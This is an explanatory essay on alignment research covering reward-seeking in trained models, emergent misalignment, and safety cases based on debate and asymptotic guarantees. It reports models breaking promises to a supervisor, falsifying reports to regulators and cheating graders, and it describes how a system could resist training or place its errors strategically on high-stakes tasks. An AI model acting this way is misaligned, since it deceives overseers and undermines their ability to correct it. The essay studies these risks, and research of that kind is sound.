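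*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares training to Bayesian updating, in which data cannot change the odds between hypotheses that predict the same thing. In its example, a coding agent's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from another model. Wanting reward and wanting exactly this sum for its own sake lead to the same behavior in training, so the relative influence of the two motivations depends on which one the network tended towards at the start.

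*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that all fit training as well as possible. Redwood doesn't consider reward-seeking especially likely among these, and thinks it far from certain that training produces any of them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains motivations even less than actions, and describes this as an opportunity as well as a risk. If good motivations are compatible with the rewarded actions, developers might be able to preserve them even when training rewards bad behaviour.

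For CoinRun, the remedy is to vary the position of the coin in training. If the coin were elsewhere in one level in a hundred, always running right would earn up to 1% less than seeking the coin, and by the simple model above, training would eventually favor seeking the coin. This remedy doesn't work against reward-seeking, because an agent that seeks reward would find the coin wherever it was, and would still earn full reward in any new training environment whose grader it understood.

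### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

Researchers can still separate reward-seeking from the intended goal by changing what a model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe a method for doing this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that want approval to protect some other goal.

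Their main experiments use choices of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of made-up memos, news articles and other documents in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy then uses single quotes much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

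The researchers used documents because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt, or recognize a test, though a prompt would have been simpler. The documents had to describe two parties with opposed preferences so that the researchers could tell which party the model was following. In an early experiment, they gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership only documents about a preference in European law. The model concluded that the leadership must share the preference, and adopted it.

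The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it did so for every version except the one trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already leaned that way.

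They then applied the method to four checkpoints saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents about any authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

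In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The researchers trained the earliest and latest checkpoints on documents about whether the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task, then compared them.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed that the grader rewards honesty |
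|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

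This is strong evidence against Turner's expectation in 2022 that reward would not be a primary motive. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it gave up the task 91% of the time, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the task done. This is close to Turner's test for a reward optimizer, which is whether it chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The documents may have exaggerated the effect by drawing attention to honesty in general, since both versions of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after reading them than the original had before.

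However, the result does not support the argument from convergence. The o3 checkpoints had not tried every action, and no theorem predicted how their goals would change. Their pretraining data also included text about graders, as in the case Turner conceded in 2025. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding tasks they tested.

Other evidence shows that thinking about the grader can help a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's study of its model Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between training environments that were easier to cheat and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

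The effect doesn't appear in every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The later checkpoint didn't side with the grader more than the earlier one did. So reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to produce a measurable effect, and the model, the amount of training or the tasks must also matter.

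### Why some traits spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to calculate which traits training will spread. The equation relates the change in a trait's frequency to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. If a round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by its reward and rescales the total to 1, the share that mentions the grader rises from 50% to 60%. The equation gives the same result. The covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.05, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives an increase of 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

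A trait can become more or less common during training without causing the reward. In one experiment, the reward depended only on a hidden measure of an action's quality. As the equation predicted, a separate trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change in frequency.

Both sides can use this result. Turner's point about the button still holds, because training can't reinforce thoughts that never occur. But once such thoughts occur even rarely, they can spread quickly. Pretraining on human text can easily lead a model to mention the grader in one answer in a million. If those answers kept earning 1.5 times as much reward as the rest, they would make up half of all answers after about 34 rounds.

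In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The online essay *Physics of RL* finds the same in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start.

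A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each environment has a trick that works only there, while a general strategy works in all of them. Each round in which a trick or the strategy works adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of its strength. The general strategy starts a billion times weaker than each trick, a deficit of 20.7 in logarithms. After 3,000 rounds in a single environment, the general strategy and that environment's trick have both gained 30, so the trick is still a billion times stronger. If the 3,000 rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick gains only 0.3, while the general strategy still gains 30 and becomes about 8,000 times stronger than any of them.

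So more varied training may not fix a misdirected goal. It would have separated the coin from the right end of the level, but it may also strengthen reward-seeking. The same mechanism also favours anything else that is useful in many environments, including arithmetic and, as long as the graders are accurate, trying to do what the developers intended. When two general strategies compete, the outcome depends on how common each is at the start and how often the graders make mistakes.

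### Narrow training with wide effects

Traits can also spread to situations unlike any in training. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which models learned to cheat openly to get reward (reward hacking) and then behaved worse on quite different kinds of prompts.

With their own method, they found a related change in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. They measured how far beliefs about the grader shifted a model's choice between two ways of building a list in Python. Training to cheat raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model.

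These findings fit Turner's view that reward changes a network without giving it a goal. A theorem about the reward a model earns from cheating on tests would not predict how the model builds lists, let alone how it answers unrelated prompts. But the two cheating models did shift towards the grader, as Turner's critics feared.

Developers can also change what a model learns from its rewards by changing its training prompts. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model that a particular exploit is allowed. Using it is then no longer disobedient, so a tendency to follow instructions can earn as much reward as a tendency to cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour, although it can have unwanted effects.

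Good behaviour can also spread beyond what was trained. OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's training. The model scored better on more than 80% of over 50 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing power. It improved on seemingly unrelated behaviour even when the added training covered only one domain, and it became harder to steer towards harm.

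This is encouraging for developers who hope that intended goals will extend beyond training. But a reward-seeking model would also do well on benchmarks if it believed that a grader was rewarding good behaviour. Researchers could distinguish a reward-seeking model from one with the intended goals by giving OpenAI's model documents in which the grader rewards deception but the model's developers want honesty, and seeing whether it still tells the truth.

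## Can a safety case for an AI system rest on asymptotic guarantees?

Experiments like those on o3 show what particular models pursue in particular tasks. Developers also have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use on tasks that nobody has tested, and a safety case is one way to justify that decision. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. They report that several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases, or similar documents, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

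An alignment safety case has to show that a system will not take seriously harmful actions on its own, even though it could. Earlier safety case sketches for AI relied on test results and mostly argued that a system was unable to do serious harm or that safeguards would contain it. Buhl and colleagues, including members of UK AISI's alignment team, wrote the first sketch that uses a theory of training as its main evidence.

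### Between testing and proof

UK AISI's alignment team chose asymptotic guarantees, combined with evidence that training converges, as a compromise between testing current models and full formal verification. Pfau (2025) explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that tests can hardly cover every case in advance, while full verification would require proving, for example, that no input can make a model write code with a hidden backdoor.

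UK AISI's team began with honesty, arguing that many routes to large-scale harm involve deception and that people could ask an honest system whether a plan might do harm. The sketch uses a stricter but simpler standard, counting a system as honest if its answers are correct. In 2025 the team thought it was far from having such a safety case. Training might not converge to the best play, false arguments might be too hard to refute, and a capable model might choose where to make its remaining errors.

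### How debate is supposed to work

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. One system gives an answer and another challenges it. A human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides which is right, and that decision determines both systems' rewards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The challenger claims that one function returns a wrong value for some input. The other system traces the function step by step, the challenger disputes a step that calls a library, and the argument then depends on which version of the library the live program uses. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

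If every claim splits into ten subclaims, a debate five levels deep reaches only one of 100,000 possible end points. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which follows one path through an enormous tree of possible moves but is still evidence of who plays better. The comparison holds only if both players are strong.

The sketch concerns an AI research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers check the paper and reset the data centre. To argue that this is safe, the developers would have to defend four claims.

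| Claim | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible | Mostly empirical: rewards have levelled off, and no better strategies remain untried | No reliable way to show that none remain |
| A system that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | Asymptotic: a proof about the game's equilibria. Empirical: tests of human judges | Arguments too hard to refute, and systematic human error |
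| The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, during use | Continued training during use, with evidence that it works as planned | Fails where developers can't correct errors in time |
| The setting can tolerate an error rate of ε | Empirical: analysis of how the system could do harm | Subtle or coordinated errors |

In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem behind the second claim concerns whether debate in equilibrium gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument. Whether examining every argument would find the truth depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but a system could learn to exploit their systematic ones. Some true claims may also have no step-by-step argument, because experts know them only from long experience. Some false claims may win because a word changes meaning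 between subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim can't notice the change.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In older forms of debate, a player can win with an argument that both players know is wrong. Suppose x is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest player claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest player knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. It has to challenge one, and it loses if it challenges a true one. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

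The problem first appeared when Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Dishonest debaters won with long, complicated arguments in which neither side could find the flaw. Barnes had fixed several other weaknesses in the rules but got stuck on this one. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and a former chief scientist of UK AISI, gave this account in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation.

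Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the error. The prover divides its claim into subclaims as before. Its opponent, the estimator, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains or loses points in proportion to the estimator's error.

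Suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points otherwise, so its average gain is zero. The same is true if it says "too high". To gain points on average, the prover would have to know where the factor is.

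The estimator can also defeat some honest arguments by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being flawed, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so the argument has a stability factor of 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a factor of 100, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the argument could be certain to fail. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

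Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium. With ε = 1%, the guarantee is 95% correct answers. If the stability factor is 4 and there are five levels of subclaims, the prover must have a stable argument whose subclaims it can all answer, with exceptions on the order of one question in 400,000. Training must also bring both players within about 2.4 millionths of their best achievable scores, in a game whose last round alone can be worth a full point. With ten subclaims per claim, the bound on the estimator's computing effort is about 4.5×10^22 times the length of the question, ignoring constants. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a real system might do well without meeting them, but the theorem would then no longer be the reason to trust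 it.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof. Buhl and colleagues had built their sketch around this protocol before it was published, so their example also shows why a safety case needs independent checks of its mathematics.

A theorem about the best play does not apply to a system that training has not brought to that level. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues found that specially prepared language models could resist reinforcement learning, and they warn that this could undermine safety cases based on debate. Experiments so far cover only short debates. According to Irving, the accuracy of mid-2026 models dropped sharply after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours.

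### Where the last 1% of errors falls

Even if all the theorem's conditions hold, the system can still make errors. Suppose it handles 10,000 tasks, of which 1% are high-stakes, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 1%. The system could then fail on all 100 high-stakes tasks without violating the guarantee.

If a system's failures are random, about 99 of them fall on ordinary tasks and one on a high-stakes task. But a system that fails on all 100 high-stakes tasks and none of the others also satisfies the guarantee. Testers who used only ordinary tasks would find an error rate of about 1% in the first system and no errors in the second, so the far more dangerous system would look better.

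UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats the failures as random, while the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls them strategically. Failures could also concentrate on high-stakes tasks without any strategy, if those tasks are unusual and the system handles unusual tasks badly. ε would have to be 0.01% to guarantee that no more than 1% of the high-stakes tasks fail, however the errors are distributed. If only one task in a million were high-stakes, ε would have to be one in 100 million.

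Repeated checks reduce random errors much more than strategic ones. In the sketch, a second copy of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each check had an independent 1% chance of missing a false claim, all three would miss it one time in a million with three checks. But if the claim exploits a bias that all the judges share, all three checks will miss it.

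A system might also do harm without making any of the errors that the guarantee bounds. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes tasks with many correct solutions, where a misaligned system could keep choosing the solutions that serve some other purpose. Pfau gives the example of a research assistant that gives only reasonable answers but systematically hides one promising line of research.

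### When there is time to correct mistakes

How much these errors matter depends on the setting. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage, from high-stakes settings, where they can do a lot. In a low-stakes setting, developers can keep training the system while people use it and correct new kinds of errors before they do much damage.

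Buhl and colleagues give a regret bound for this case. Suppose a single decision can lose at most D, and the developers retrain the system after every k decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most on the order of D·k·√T. If the objective still leaves an error rate of ε, the bound has a second term, D·ε·T. For D = $10, k = 10, ε = 1% and a million decisions, each term is $100,000, or 10 cents per decision, ignoring constants. After 100 million decisions, the first term is 1 cent per decision, but the second is still 10 cents. With continued training, the average loss from adapting to new situations therefore shrinks toward zero, but the average loss from the residual error does not.

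Retraining after a catastrophe can only improve later decisions, so the third and fourth claims of the sketch fail in high-stakes settings. Other designs rely on mentors because of this compounding risk. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about candidate actions before the system takes any of them, but they don't think this would be enough by itself.

One argument for treating a sealed data centre as a low-stakes setting is that serious sabotage of the research done there would take many bad actions. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, and sabotage takes 50 bad ones. With an error rate of 1%, a run contains ten errors on average, and if errors are random, 50 in one run will practically never happen. But a system that made 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average. Resetting the data centre keeps runs from building on one another, but this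 pattern could still occur if the system makes all its errors on one kind of question. The safety case would need a limit on the errors in each run, not just on the average across runs.

### An agent that eventually stops seeking power

An earlier proposal, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020), used an asymptotic guarantee to limit an AI system's goals without requiring its answers to be correct. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, communicates with the operator by text, and is designed to maximize only its reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so any power the agent gained outside would come too late to increase that reward.

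The agent also has to believe this. It might suppose that its reward is the number the operator enters, or the number the computer's memory finally holds. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the data. Under the second, the agent might gain reward by tricking the operator into having the memory changed after leaving the room.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to models that need a lot of memory during an episode, since predicting both the room and the outside world should take more memory than predicting the room alone. They prove that a severe enough penalty can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired that, from some episode onward, the agent uses only models in which it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true model of the world and that accurate but dangerous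 models need more memory than the true one. Their evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among programs that did well on a set of standard tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

Like other asymptotic guarantees, the theorem sets no limit on the harm done before convergence, and Cohen and colleagues admit that they can make only informal claims about that period. They expect the agent to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This expectation is plausible, but it is what a safety case would most need to establish.

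Cohen's *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that an agent that correctly learns what people value from its observations cannot be safe for its whole life with probability 1, although it may still be safe in the limit. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince such an agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays could flip the bits in its memory to produce exactly that sequence, and the probability of this is tiny but not zero.

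Cohen is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays and uses the example to ask what designers should aim for. One reply proposes the kind of bound common in learning theory, which guarantees that the agent is close to optimal by a given time with at least a stated probability. A developer doesn't need probability 1. In practice, a system with a one in a billion chance of catastrophe over its lifetime would be far better than one that is certain to become safe at some unknown date.

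### A limit on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove a guarantee of this more practical kind. They propose a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be too high. Nobody knows the true probability, so they look for an upper limit on it. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee acts only when every member considers the action safe enough, the member with the correct theory must agree. To keep absurd theories from blocking everything, the guardrail ignores those that are too improbable given the data.

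For example, suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and predict that an action will do harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 80%. The weighted average probability of harm is 0.27%. The guardrail instead keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. Its limit is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 5%, it keeps the first two theories, and the limit is 1%. With α = 0.05%, it keeps all three, and the limit is 80%.

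If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the limit is valid at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true theory has a prior probability of 10%, for example, setting α to 0.05% makes the limit valid at every step with a probability of about 99.5%. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That result holds only after some finite time, which the theorem doesn't determine.

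The guardrail also addresses the memory cell problem. "Harm occurs" and "the records show harm" are different theories, but they make the same predictions until the records first fail. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

Like most Bayesian guarantees, this one holds only if the true theory is among those considered. If that theory has a prior weight of 2^−1000, α must be even smaller, and the guardrail has to account for theories that the data have almost completely refuted. Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on slot machines that explode when they pay out too much. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with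 a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

They list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. A real guardrail would also have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. The guarantee doesn't yet cover such approximation errors.

### The programme in 2026

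UK AISI has turned the gaps in its sketch into research problems for outside experts. It says its Alignment Project, which funds such work, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round. In February 2026 the British government announced the first 60 grants and a £27 million fund (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

Irving and other members of the alignment team have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. Its founders wrote in June 2026 that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks or any other learners powerful enough to plausibly reach human-level AI. They want to prove guarantees for alignment under certain assumptions about training, rather than asymptotic guarantees for neural networks. They would then bring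 real training as close as possible to those assumptions, even if it never meets them exactly. They also call a method like debate useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that nobody could yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical model, that any current method for supervising systems more capable than people would work reliably at scale, and that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. Irving also co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, whose theorem is consistent with these statements because it covers only stable arguments and players that have reached an equilibrium.

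Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case from their sketch. They expect developers to combine asymptotic guarantees with other evidence, such as tests of behaviour and studies of what happens inside a model. They argue that several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each has flaws. If two arguments each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system and failed independently, both would miss it only 1% of the time. But a system that can deceive its developers might defeat both arguments in the same way, so the second would add little.
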